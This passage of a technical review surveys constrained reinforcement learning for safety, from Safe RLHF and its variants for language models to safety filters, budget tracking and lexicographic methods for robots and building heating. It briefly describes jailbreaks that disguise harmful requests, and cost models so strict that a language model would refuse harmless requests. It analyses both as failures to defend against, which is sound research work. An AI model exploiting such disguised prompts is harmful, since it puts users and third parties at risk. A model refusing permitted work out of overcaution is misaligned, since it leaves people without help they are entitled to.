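A language model can help with requests it should refuse, so its developers also have to choose between setting a limit on harm and penalizing it. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly adjust it by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each response a score. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, which is usually the version from before this stage. In this setup, the prompt is the state and the response is the action. If people weigh helpfulness and harm together in a single choice, the reward model learns from their choices how heavily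 to penalize harm, without anyone setting that weight explicitly.

### Separate scores for help and harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The crowdworkers also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and a response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. One model learned a reward from the helpfulness rankings. Another learned a cost from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, with positive costs for unsafe responses and negative costs for safe ones. Crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when they judged the two qualities separately (69 percent of the time for helpfulness and 67 percent for harmlessness) than when they made a single overall judgement (62 percent).

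Dai and colleagues first formulate the problem as maximising expected reward while keeping the cost of every response to every prompt at or below zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they instead constrain the expected cost over prompts and responses, and use a Lagrangian method to set the weight on the cost.

Researchers trained the Alpaca-7B model in three rounds. The share of harmful responses to their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. From the second round on, they added prompts that had exposed failures in the current model, so the constraint wasn't the only cause of the improvement.

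Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, each in a weighted sum rather than a hinge penalty. Weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjusted weight.

### What a finite weight leaves behind

The penalty for drifting from the reference model has a side effect on safety. For a fixed weight w and a single prompt, training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

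Σ π(y)·[r(y) − w·c(y)] − β·Σ π(y)·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Here r(y) and c(y) are the reward and cost of response y, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the drift penalty. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp((r(y) − w·c(y))/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To check it, solve this equation for r(y) − w·c(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

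β·ln Z − β·Σ π(y)·ln(π(y)/π\*(y))

The last sum is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the maximum.

An exponential is never zero, so any response the reference model can produce keeps some probability at every finite weight, just as every action does under entropy regularisation.

Suppose a prompt has one unsafe response and one safe response, and the reference model gives them at odds of 1 to 9. The unsafe response has a reward advantage of 1 and an extra weighted cost of 3, and β is 1. The new odds are

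(1/9)·exp((1 − 3)/1) ≈ 0.015

so about 1.5 percent of responses are still unsafe. The table changes these numbers one or two at a time.

| Change | Odds of the unsafe response | Share of unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.015 | 1.5% |
| Weighted cost 6 | 0.00075 | 0.07% |
| Reward advantage 4 | 0.30 | 23% |
| Reference odds 9 to 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.0000000002 | almost 0% |
| β = 0.1, reward advantage 4 | 2,447 | 99.96% |

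Doubling the weight cuts the share of unsafe responses twentyfold. But the same weight has to work for every prompt, and harmful requests can easily resemble the cases in the third and fourth rows. Dai and colleagues give the example of somebody asking how to become a serial killer. A complete answer scores higher on helpfulness than a refusal, so the dangerous answer has a large reward advantage. A *jailbreak*, a prompt that disguises a harmful request, can make an unsafe response likely under the reference model.

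The last two rows show what happens when the drift penalty is weak. The formula then reduces to the earlier exchange rule, so the model almost never gives the unsafe response if the response's weighted cost exceeds its reward advantage, and almost always gives it otherwise.

*Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) trains a model for emotional support conversations with a large penalty for unsafe replies to people at high risk. The paper proves that the probability of a safe reply approaches one as the penalty goes to infinity. It treats this result only as motivation, because any real penalty is finite and a few people at high risk may still get an unsafe reply.

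### Safety compensation

Raising the penalty weight can't fix a limit that already permits unsafe responses. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem *safety compensation* in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers one prompt very safely, with a cost of −10, and another unsafely, with a cost of 5. The average cost is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, but the safe answer doesn't reduce any harm caused by the unsafe one.

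A limit on expected cost lets safe responses offset unsafe ones, and the results of Liu and colleagues suggest how much. They trained Llama-2-7B with a limit of zero on the average cost. At their preferred weight of 0.4, the average cost was −0.58, with a standard deviation of 16.7. If the costs roughly followed a normal distribution, about 49 percent of the responses were unsafe. At a weight of 1, the average cost was −9.47, and the same calculation gives 22 percent. Liu and colleagues preferred the lower weight because it met the limit with a higher reward (4.26 against 2.90). That was the right choice for the constrained problem, where the goal is to maximize reward while keeping the average cost within the limit.

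Peng and colleagues use a hinge on each response's cost to prevent safe responses from compensating for unsafe ones. Training uses only the reward for a safe response, but subtracts a weighted cost from the reward for an unsafe one. The weight grows with the average violation and never falls, but it is capped. They prove that the hinge version is equivalent to a limit on every response, but the proof lets the weight grow without bound. With the cap, the method is a hinge penalty with a finite weight.

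They compared their method with Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B and the smaller Llama3.2-3B, using prompts from the dataset that Dai and colleagues released. A cost model evaluated the responses to held-out prompts from that dataset. GPT-4 evaluated the responses to a different set of prompts, drawn mostly from four other collections of safety tests.

| Model | Training | Average cost (limit 0) | Unsafe by cost model | Unsafe by GPT-4 | Change in reward |
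|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | Hinge per response | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Hinge per response | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% | +0.16 |

Both Safe RLHF models averaged well below the limit, yet 9 and 23 percent of their responses were unsafe. In a separate experiment with Alpaca-7B, about a third of the responses in each training batch were still unsafe at the end of Safe RLHF, compared with only a few of the 128 responses under the new method.

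The hinge cut unsafe responses by more than half according to the cost model, and by about two fifths according to GPT-4. GPT-4's ratings are more trustworthy because the cost model also supplied the training signal. By GPT-4's ratings, more than a quarter of responses were still unsafe with the hinge.

Other things besides the hinge differed in this comparison, although Peng and colleagues treat it as a test of the hinge alone. For Alpaca-7B they used the Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had published, and for Llama3.2-3B they trained their own method with a learning rate two and a half times as high. Some of the gain may come from these differences. The cap on the weight probably doesn't explain most of the remaining failures either, because they set β to 0.05. At that value, the formula above reduces the probability of a response to almost zero if its weighted cost exceeds its reward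 advantage. Incomplete training and unfamiliar prompts are more plausible causes.

### The case for a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that a fixed weight is better than an adjusted one, as long as the penalty is a hinge. They maximise

E[r] − w·max(E[c] − d, 0)

where d is the limit. This hinge applies to the average cost, whereas Peng and colleagues apply theirs to each response. Compensation between prompts is therefore still possible, and Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety only in expectation. They consider a worst-case limit on every response too brittle to optimise.

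Their guarantee uses the same comparison as the earlier bound on the probability of a breach. Let π\* be the best policy that meets the limit, and let π̂ be the policy that maximises the penalised objective, with a violation of v. Since π\* incurs no penalty and π̂ has the higher total,

E_π̂[r] − w·v ≥ E_π\*[r], and therefore v ≤ (E_π̂[r] − E_π\*[r]) / w

If every reward lies between −R and R, the difference in rewards is at most 2R, so a penalty weight of 2R/ε keeps the violation at or below ε.

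The published theorem asks for only half that weight, R/ε. Its proof assumes that the best safe policy has a reward of at least zero, which the theorem doesn't state. Suppose R = 1 and ε = 0.1, so that the theorem asks for w = 10. If the only safe policy has a reward of −1, and another policy has a reward of 1 and a violation of 0.15, their totals are −1 and −0.5. The unsafe policy wins with a violation above 0.1. The error costs only a factor of two. (The theorem also leaves out the drift penalty. Including it adds β times the drift of π\* to the top of the fraction.)

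The size of the weight matters more. Pandit and colleagues train with w = 20, which they chose by trying several values, without using R. Their cost score runs from 0 to 1 and their limit is about 0.5, so a violation can't exceed about 0.5. At w = 20 the corrected bound is R/10, which is tighter than that only if R is below 5. Rewards in the evaluation by Liu and colleagues, which followed the method of Dai and colleagues, had a standard deviation of about 6, so the theorem probably guarantees nothing at w = 20. Even a model that meets the limit could give plainly harmful answers to half of all prompts, because the limit applies to the average cost.

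The evidence therefore has to come from the experiments. Pandit and colleagues also built a new cost model, trained on labels of safe and unsafe responses instead of rankings, and tested each change separately. The table shows how people judged the responses to JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 harmful prompts.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted weight | 57.0% | 47.0% |
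| Safe RLHF | Fixed hinge | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | Adjusted weight | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Fixed hinge | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Each change helped on its own, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate gains. WildGuard, an automatic safety classifier from another team, gave similar results, classifying 93.5 percent of the full method's responses as safe. In a separate comparison on 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred the full method to Safe RLHF about 59 percent of the time on harmlessness and 54 percent on helpfulness, counting each tie as half a win.

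These results don't contradict the finding by Dai and colleagues that fixed weights did worse, because that study tested weighted sums. A hinge penalty doesn't reward extra caution, which may be why a weight of 20 didn't make this model useless. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty's shape from the effect of its size. If the adjusted weight happened to stay low, it would do worse than a fixed weight of 20 for that reason alone. The building study by Chen and colleagues left a similar question open.

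In language model training, raising the penalty weight still makes responses safer but less helpful. When Pandit and colleagues let the weight vary between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreaks remained unsafe. When they fixed it at 30, every response was in the safe region, but many had low helpfulness scores.

The cost model's large effect points to another weakness, which no choice of penalty can fix. On 1,000 labelled examples, Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model marked 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe. They attribute this to the rankings, which force the model to give one of two safe responses a higher cost and sometimes push that cost above zero. Dai and colleagues had reported accuracies between 85 and 96 percent for the same kind of classification. The two results are hard to reconcile and suggest that a cost model's accuracy depends heavily on the test data.

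### Testing a model before accepting it

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a pass-or-fail test after training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside some of the prompts for testing.
2. Train a candidate model on the rest with a Lagrangian method, using a stricter limit than the real one so that the candidate is likely to pass.
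3. Run the candidate on the reserved prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost.
4. Accept the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

With m test responses, the bound is their average cost plus t·s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution. Under the theorem, the procedure has a probability of at most δ of returning a model whose true average cost is above the limit. With δ = 0.1, that happens in at most 10 percent of runs.

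This applies only to the average cost measured by a learned cost model, not to single responses, and it doesn't account for the cost model's mistakes. It also assumes that test prompts are independent, that their average cost is close to normally distributed, and that users will send the same mix of prompts after deployment. Chittepu and colleagues note that harmful prompts may become more common, or users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

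The figures from Liu and colleagues show that a candidate can pass a test on average cost even though perhaps half of its responses are unsafe. With 4,000 test responses, an average cost of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 16.7, the upper bound at δ = 0.1 is about −0.24, which is low enough to pass. A developer could instead set an upper bound on the share of unsafe responses. Showing with 90 percent confidence that this share is below 1 percent takes 230 test responses with no failures.

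The 10 percent also applies to only one run of the procedure. A developer who keeps training new candidates until one passes gets a much weaker guarantee. If 20 unsafe candidates each had a 10 percent chance of passing on fresh test data, the chance that at least one would pass is 88 percent.

In 30 trials with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, the procedure never returned a model with an average cost above the limit. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, 30 straight successes would have a probability of about 4 percent, so the result supports the theorem. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials show that the stricter training limit worked, but they don't show whether the test can catch an unsafe model. Chittepu and colleagues also lowered the limit on Llama3.2-3B in steps from 0 to −12. Their method met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. They ran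 each setting only once.

### Limits on more than the average

Several papers from 2026 try to address the difference between average safety and the safety individual users receive. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) consider a developer who wants to fine-tune a safe model on new data while preserving its ability to refuse. For each safety example, they measure the drop in the log-probability of the desired safe response. They require that this drop exceed 0.1 for no more than 5 percent of the examples.

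A count of failures changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient for training. The method replaces it with a ramp that is never lower than the count. At the settings used, the ramp is ten times the amount by which an example has worsened, or zero if it has improved. This again applies a hinge to each example and then limits the average, so examples that improve can't make up for those that worsen. The limit on the average is strict enough to imply the 5 percent limit on failures. The researchers fine-tuned three models on data in which half of the examples were harmful, and report that the method consistently did better than existing defences. The constraint covers only the safety examples in the dataset, and because training estimates it from small batches, the model can still break it.

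*Every Sample Counts* (2026) compares limits on each example with limits on averages and with a fixed penalty. In a test with Llama2-7b, the fixed penalty had the same weight for safe and unsafe prompts. This weight was much too high for safe prompts, where it penalized refusals, and too low for unsafe ones. Setting the weights through limits on averages made the model more likely to refuse unsafe prompts, but the probability of a refusal varied more from prompt to prompt.

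Refusing too much is also a failure and needs its own limit. *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which trains models that take both images and text, sets one limit on harmful answers to harmful prompts and another on refusals of benign prompts. It uses a version of the constrained GRPO method described earlier, with a separately adjusted weight for each limit. A model that refuses everything to meet the harm limit therefore breaks the refusal limit.

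Both limits are still averages, but they leave less room than the limit in Safe RLHF for safe responses to offset harmful ones. The harm score is a probability, so it can't fall below zero, and a very safe response can offset only a little. If the limit were 5 percent, at most 10 percent of responses to harmful prompts could have a harm score above 0.5. By contrast, in the example from Peng and colleagues, the cost of −10 could have offset a cost as high as 10.

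*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. For every possible cost level, the trained model may not exceed that level more often than a reference model does. Making many responses slightly safer therefore cannot offset a few terrible ones. The paper reports less harm than methods based on the average cost, with competitive helpfulness. However, the constraint only holds the trained model to the reference model's standard, so if 5 percent of the reference model's responses are unsafe, 5 percent of the trained model's responses can be unsafe too.

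With several limits and several adjusted weights, the oscillations from the previous section return, so the final model, which developers deploy, may be poor. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the updates to both the model and the weights to damp the oscillations, so that the final model approaches the solution.

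## Which methods keep the constraint, and what do they cost?

Fixed penalties and Lagrangian methods include safety in the sum that the policy minimises. Other methods first rule out unsafe actions or plans, then compare the rest by task cost. Several of these methods still contain a penalty.

Suppose a robot at a junction has to reach a loading bay. The short route is a ramp where it can't stop or turn back. The ramp has one clear square, then two hazardous squares, then the bay. Between the two hazardous squares, a side door opens onto a detour. Another, longer route avoids the hazard completely.

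| Route | Steps | Hazardous squares |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 4 | 2 |
| Side door | 8 | 1 |
| Long way | 10 | 0 |

With a limit of zero hazardous squares, the correct route is the long way, and a hinge penalty finds it at any weight above 3. With a limit of one, the correct route is the side door. No weighted sum selects it, because the ramp has a lower total than the side door at weights below 4, and the long way has a lower total than the side door at weights above 2.

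### Projecting actions with a model

In projection, the policy proposes an action and a model predicts the next state. If that state breaks a limit, the controller executes the nearest action that the model predicts to be safe. In Chen and colleagues' building study, the policy proposes an airflow and an amount of heating for each room. Their model turns the comfort band into linear limits on those two numbers, so the allowed actions form a polygon. The projection moves the proposal to the nearest point in that polygon.

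This guarantees that the temperature stays within its limit at the next step, provided the model is accurate and at least one action is safe. The model is needed to predict the temperature because the policy controls only airflow and heating.

Looking one step ahead doesn't help the robot at the junction. The first square of the ramp is clear, so the projection allows the move. But once the robot is on that square, it has left the viability kernel, and every available action leads into the hazard.

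In the building study, projection protected comfort from the start of training, though energy use later worsened. The review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a projection layer whose largest remaining voltage violation was about 1 percent of the nominal voltage, within the 5 percent operating band. It notes, however, that such a layer gives no hard guarantee without a fallback.

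### Safety filters

A safety filter also corrects the policy's actions, but it can take account of everything that may follow. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, give each state a harm h, which is positive when the state is unsafe. The safety value Q(s, a) is the worst harm that will ever occur if the system takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = max{h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)}

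where s′ is the next state. The filter executes the action closest to the proposed one among those with Q ≤ 0. If hazardous squares have a harm of 1 and all others −1, driving onto the ramp has a Q of 1, so the filter rejects it at the junction.

But the closest safe action to driving forward may be standing still, so a policy that keeps proposing the ramp would wait at the junction forever. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the task policy with the filter in place, using only the task reward. The policy can then learn that proposing the ramp leaves it standing still, and choose the long way. Without this step, the reward in a simulated car task fell from 19.2 to 9.0.

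With a perfect filter, the best policy trained this way is also the best of all safe policies. This result assumes deterministic dynamics and a starting state from which safety is still possible. In practice, one neural network learns the safety value and another learns the filter, so Zhang and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for the finished controller.

Their filter network also learns from a hinge penalty:

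(change to the action)² + λ·max(Q + margin, 0)

This method balances safety against staying close to the proposed action, without including the task reward. The safety weight, λ, still has to be large enough. In one test, an object moving along a line earned the most reward outside its permitted interval. Among runs that started where safety was possible, all stayed safe with the usual λ, 99.99 percent with half that value, and 0.01 percent with a quarter of it.

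The main test used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that walked near areas it must not enter. The simpler filter in the table treats the robot as a point whose velocity the filter can set directly.

| Controller | Safe runs | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Simpler filter, cautious setting | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Simpler filter, looser setting | 99.71% | 2,362 |
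| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |

Keeping the system safe reduced the reward by about 3 percent. Over 4,096 runs, about 2 were unsafe with FAITH and about 12 with the simpler filter, which earned nearly the same reward. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the controller on a real humanoid robot but didn't measure how often it failed.

### Tracking the remaining budget

If the limit applies to the accumulated cost of a run, the policy needs to know how much of it is left. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at the limit d and changes at every step:

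z ← (z − safety cost)/γ

Without discounting, z is the unused part of the limit. While z is at least zero, each step has its ordinary task cost. Once z is negative, each step has a large fixed cost n instead. The method changes only the environment, so it works with almost any learning algorithm.

If the budget is one hazardous square, the robot on the ramp has none left when it reaches the side door. If it continues straight on, its budget goes negative and the last step costs n, so the total is 3 + n. The side door costs 8, so the robot uses it if n is above 5.

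If n is infinite and some policy has a finite total cost, the optimal policy keeps every run within budget with probability 1. If n is finite, the method is a penalty again, and an optimiser may still select a policy that can go over budget if the chance is small enough. The proof also requires that the safety cost is never negative, since otherwise a run could go over budget and later return within it.

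Sootla and colleagues tested the method on simulated pendulums, a robot arm and Safety Gym. On the pendulum swing-up task, every test run stayed within budget, while Lagrangian methods and CPO had runs that went over. Even 500 runs within budget would rule out only failure rates above about 0.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In Safety Gym, a few runs still went over, and a few others did the task badly. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget in one task, but some reappeared at 10,000 and above, probably for numerical reasons.

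A policy trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 also worked when the designer set the budget after training. Without the budget in the state, a policy for a double pendulum left much of its budget unused and did the task worse. But the method doesn't prevent violations during training, the original version handles only one limit, and each added limit would enlarge the state.

Jiang and colleagues, who also track accumulated cost, show that the form of the penalty determines the kind of limit. Giving every over-budget run the same total penalty corresponds to a limit on the probability of going over budget, while penalizing the excess corresponds to a limit on the average excess. The penalty's weight determines how strict the limit is, so a designer who wants the probability of going over budget limited to exactly 1 percent still has to search for the right weight.

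*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra state variable. Each violation reduces the credit for the current reward and all later rewards, as if the run might have ended there. The method suits limits such as the load on a joint, where each violation matters when it occurs rather than as part of a total. It can't enforce an exact budget, because the policy can't distinguish a first violation from a second without the accumulated cost in its state. The paper also shows that the total cost can grow without bound while its measure of survival stays the same.

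### Computing what the budget still allows

With budget tracking, the policy has to learn by trial and error which actions will exceed the budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) first ignores the task and calculates V(s), the lowest expected safety cost that any policy can achieve from state s, and Q(s, a), the lowest after taking action a. An action is allowed if Q(s, a) is no more than the remaining budget, and the task policy chooses only among allowed actions.

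At the junction, Q is 1 for the ramp and 0 for the long way. A budget of zero therefore rules out the ramp before the robot enters it. A budget of one allows the ramp, but after the first hazardous square it allows only the side door.

In a deterministic system, this method keeps every run within budget and doesn't exclude any deterministic policy that meets the limit. Random events require a different update. Suppose the side door jams on half of all trips and the budget is 1.5. The lowest expected cost of the ramp is then 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the robot may enter. After the first hazardous square it has 0.5 left, and if the door has jammed, it has no allowed action. Brahmanage and Kumar instead use

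new budget = V(s′) + (budget − Q(s, a))/γ

Without discounting, this gives a budget of 1 if the door has jammed and 0 if it is open. Half of the trips then have a total cost of 2 and half have a total cost of 1, so the average is exactly 1.5. The guarantee holds only on average, and the method may exclude some policies that would also have met the limit.

When there are several limits, Brahmanage and Kumar calculate a safe set for each and keep only the states and actions that are in all of them. But their proof that a safe action always exists covers only the case of one limit. Suppose the robot may not enter any hazardous square and has enough battery for six steps. The junction is in both safe sets, because the long way avoids the hazard and the ramp takes only four steps. However, no action is in both, because the ramp enters the hazard and the long way takes ten steps. A joint calculation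 would put both budgets into the state and count a state as unsafe once either runs out. It would correctly find that the junction is already a lost state, but every further limit adds a dimension to the state.

Policies trained from recorded data on 38 benchmark tasks kept the average cost within the limit on every task, but single runs could still go far over it. In one task, the average cost was 0.79 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 2.10. On the 21 Safety Gym tasks, the average normalised reward was 0.38, against 0.54 for a competing method, CDT, whose average cost was 6 percent over the limit.

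They also trained a ship controller on about two years of traffic records from the Singapore Strait. In congested conditions, it came too close to another vessel at a rate of 26 percent, compared with 30 percent for the human captains, and it reached its destination in 88 percent of runs. Three competing methods had fewer close encounters but reached the destination less often.

### The epigraph form

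The epigraph form introduces a cap z on the task cost and looks for the lowest cap that a safe plan can meet:

minimise z subject to max{worst violation, task cost − z} ≤ 0

For a given z, the method finds the plan that makes the larger of the two terms as small as possible. If the result is zero or less, that plan is safe and its task cost is no more than z. With a violation of 1 on each hazardous square and 0 elsewhere, the junction gives these values:

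| Cap z | Ramp | Side door | Long way | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest cap that works is 10, the task cost of the long way. The designer doesn't set a weight, and the shape of the trade-off curve doesn't matter.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* that the smallest cap equals the lowest task cost achievable while satisfying the constraint at every moment. The proof assumes a deterministic system, with limits on how abruptly its dynamics, costs and constraints can change. The combined value also changes continuously, which makes it easier for a neural network to learn. With an ordinary state constraint, the value can jump where safety becomes impossible.

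In simulations of several agents avoiding obstacles and each other, and of legged robots avoiding walls, Wang and colleagues report nearly the lowest task cost and the fewest violations among six methods. With the wrong cap z, however, the epigraph form also trades safety against task cost. In their tests, a cap that was too low greatly increased violations and barely reduced task cost, while one that was too high reduced violations but increased task cost. The corridor shows the effect of a low cap. At z = 8, both hazardous routes score 1 and the long way scores 2, so the method selects an unsafe route.

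### Comparing safety first

Lexicographic ordering picks the option with the smallest constraint violation and uses task cost only to break ties. At the junction, it ranks the long way first, then the side door, then the ramp. The method also gives an answer when no option is safe. If the long way is closed, for example, the robot takes the side door.

Once the designer has decided how to combine different kinds of violation, this rule guarantees the smallest achievable violation and then the lowest task cost at that level. Chen and colleagues, who used the rule as the fallback in their heating controller, point out that it corresponds to a penalty with infinite weight.

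FAITH follows a similar rule when it can't find a safe action. In a second humanoid test, a push at the start of each run sometimes made it impossible for the robot to stay out of the protected area. The robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from that area. It stayed out in 85.5 percent of runs, compared with 84.5 percent with the best simpler filter and 21.5 percent without a filter. However, its task reward was lower, at 80 compared with about 116 for the simpler filter. When every controller failed, FAITH's deepest intrusion was on average 40 percent smaller than without a filter.

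An infinite weight is often too strict when outcomes are uncertain. If one route has a collision risk of one in a billion and another two in a billion, an infinite weight favors the first even if it takes a thousand times as long. Measured risks are almost never exactly equal, so task cost would hardly ever affect the choice. Designers can add a tolerance and treat every option within it as equally safe. If they measure the tolerance from the safest available option, the method becomes a constraint whose limit depends on the lowest achievable risk.

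### Impossible limits and inaccurate models

Hard constraints need a fallback because they are sometimes impossible to meet. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump but no cooling, and some test periods could start outside the comfort band. Their "hard" predictive controller therefore used a linear penalty with a weight of 1,000, well above the threshold for an exact penalty. When no plan stays within the band, this penalty keeps the violation close to the smallest possible.

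In the main comparison, the hard controllers broke the comfort band less than the soft ones did at the largest weight, but they used 7 to 33 percent more energy. Switching between predictive control and two learning algorithms changed energy use by at most 2 percent.

The predictive controller also had perfect weather forecasts, which a real one wouldn't. On new data, its model of the house had a typical error of 0.25 degrees, while the strictest comfort band extended only 0.5 degrees either side of its centre. New measurements correct the model as it runs, so the error in use should be smaller. An optimiser with a hard limit often ends up exactly on it, where even a small error causes a violation. A safety margin makes violations less likely but reduces task performance.

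Learned safety values can be wrong in situations that the training data doesn't cover. Zhang and colleagues normally add data from runs in which the robot acts as safely as it can. Without that data, the average share of safe runs in their simplest task fell from 100 to 84 percent, and the results varied widely between training runs.

### Learning without breaking the limit

A robot that only takes routes already known to be safe may never discover a better one. For example, if only the long route is known to be safe, the robot won't detect that someone has cleared the hazard from the ramp.

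*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that stays within the limits while it learns. Wherever it lacks data, it assumes high rewards, which encourage exploration, and high costs, which restrict it. With high probability, every policy it runs meets the constraints, and the remaining loss in performance shrinks in proportion to 1/√T as the number of runs, T, grows.

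The algorithm has to start with a policy that stays below every limit, and it has to know that policy's safety costs. The margin below the limits allows exploration. If the limit is an average of 0.1 hazardous squares per trip and the long way crosses none, the robot can try the ramp on one trip in 20, even if it assumes that every attempt crosses two hazardous squares. A limit of zero leaves no margin, so the theorem doesn't apply.

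The guarantee also covers only expected costs, even in the version with separate limits for each step, so the robot in the example would still drive through the hazard on some trips. If neither a safe policy nor its costs are known in advance, an extended version first learns a safe policy, and the total violation during this phase stays below a constant.

### When the safety cost is wrong

None of these methods helps if the safety cost omits the hazard. If the robot's map doesn't show the hazard on the ramp, a projection allows the robot to take the ramp, a filter leaves that action unchanged, budget tracking counts nothing against the budget, and lexicographic ordering ranks the ramp first. A penalty also fails, because its weight multiplies a recorded violation of zero.

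Optimisation can make such errors more harmful. Suppose there are 100 hazardous shortcuts, and the map has a 1 percent chance of wrongly marking each one as safe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is marked safe is 63 percent. If one is, an optimiser searching for the quickest safe route is likely to choose it, so the robot may use that shortcut on every trip.

The measured cost can also be accurate but incomplete. FAITH measures harm by how far the robot enters a protected area, which leaves out how hard it hits somebody and how badly it injures them. The Safe RLHF cost model made the opposite error in one test, marking most safe responses as unsafe. A strict constraint on its score would make a language model refuse harmless requests. Designers therefore need to check the finished system against a separate measure of harm, whichever method they use.

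### Choosing a method

The guarantees in the table apply to the ideal version of each method, with exact models and values.

| Method | Guarantee | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | The limit holds over the steps the model predicts | An accurate model and a fallback |
| Safety filter | The limit holds at every step | Deterministic dynamics, the safety value of every action and a start inside the viability kernel |
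| Budget tracking | No run exceeds its budget, if the penalty is infinite | A safety cost that is never negative and that the system can measure as it acts |
| Budget-conditioned reachability | Every run is within budget in a deterministic system; the average is within budget in a random one | The lowest future safety cost from every state, calculated jointly if there are several limits |
| Epigraph form | The limit holds at every step, at the lowest possible task cost | Deterministic dynamics and the right cap |
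| Lexicographic ordering | The smallest possible violation, then the lowest task cost | A way to combine violations and a tolerance for near-ties |

A penalty is the right choice when violations are tolerable and the designer can quantify how bad they are. Suppose the hazard on the ramp is only a wet floor, and each wet square adds wheel cleaning that takes as long as one step. The ramp then takes the time of 4 + 2 = 6 steps, the side door 9 and the long way 10, so the robot should take the ramp. If cleaning takes as long as four steps per square, the totals are 12, 12 and 10, and the robot should go the long way.

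Heating a house can be similar. Liebeskind and colleagues found that the energy needed to avoid one more degree-hour of discomfort grew about a hundredfold over the range of weights they tested. Under a hard limit, the owner would have to pay for even the degree-hours that take the most energy to avoid.
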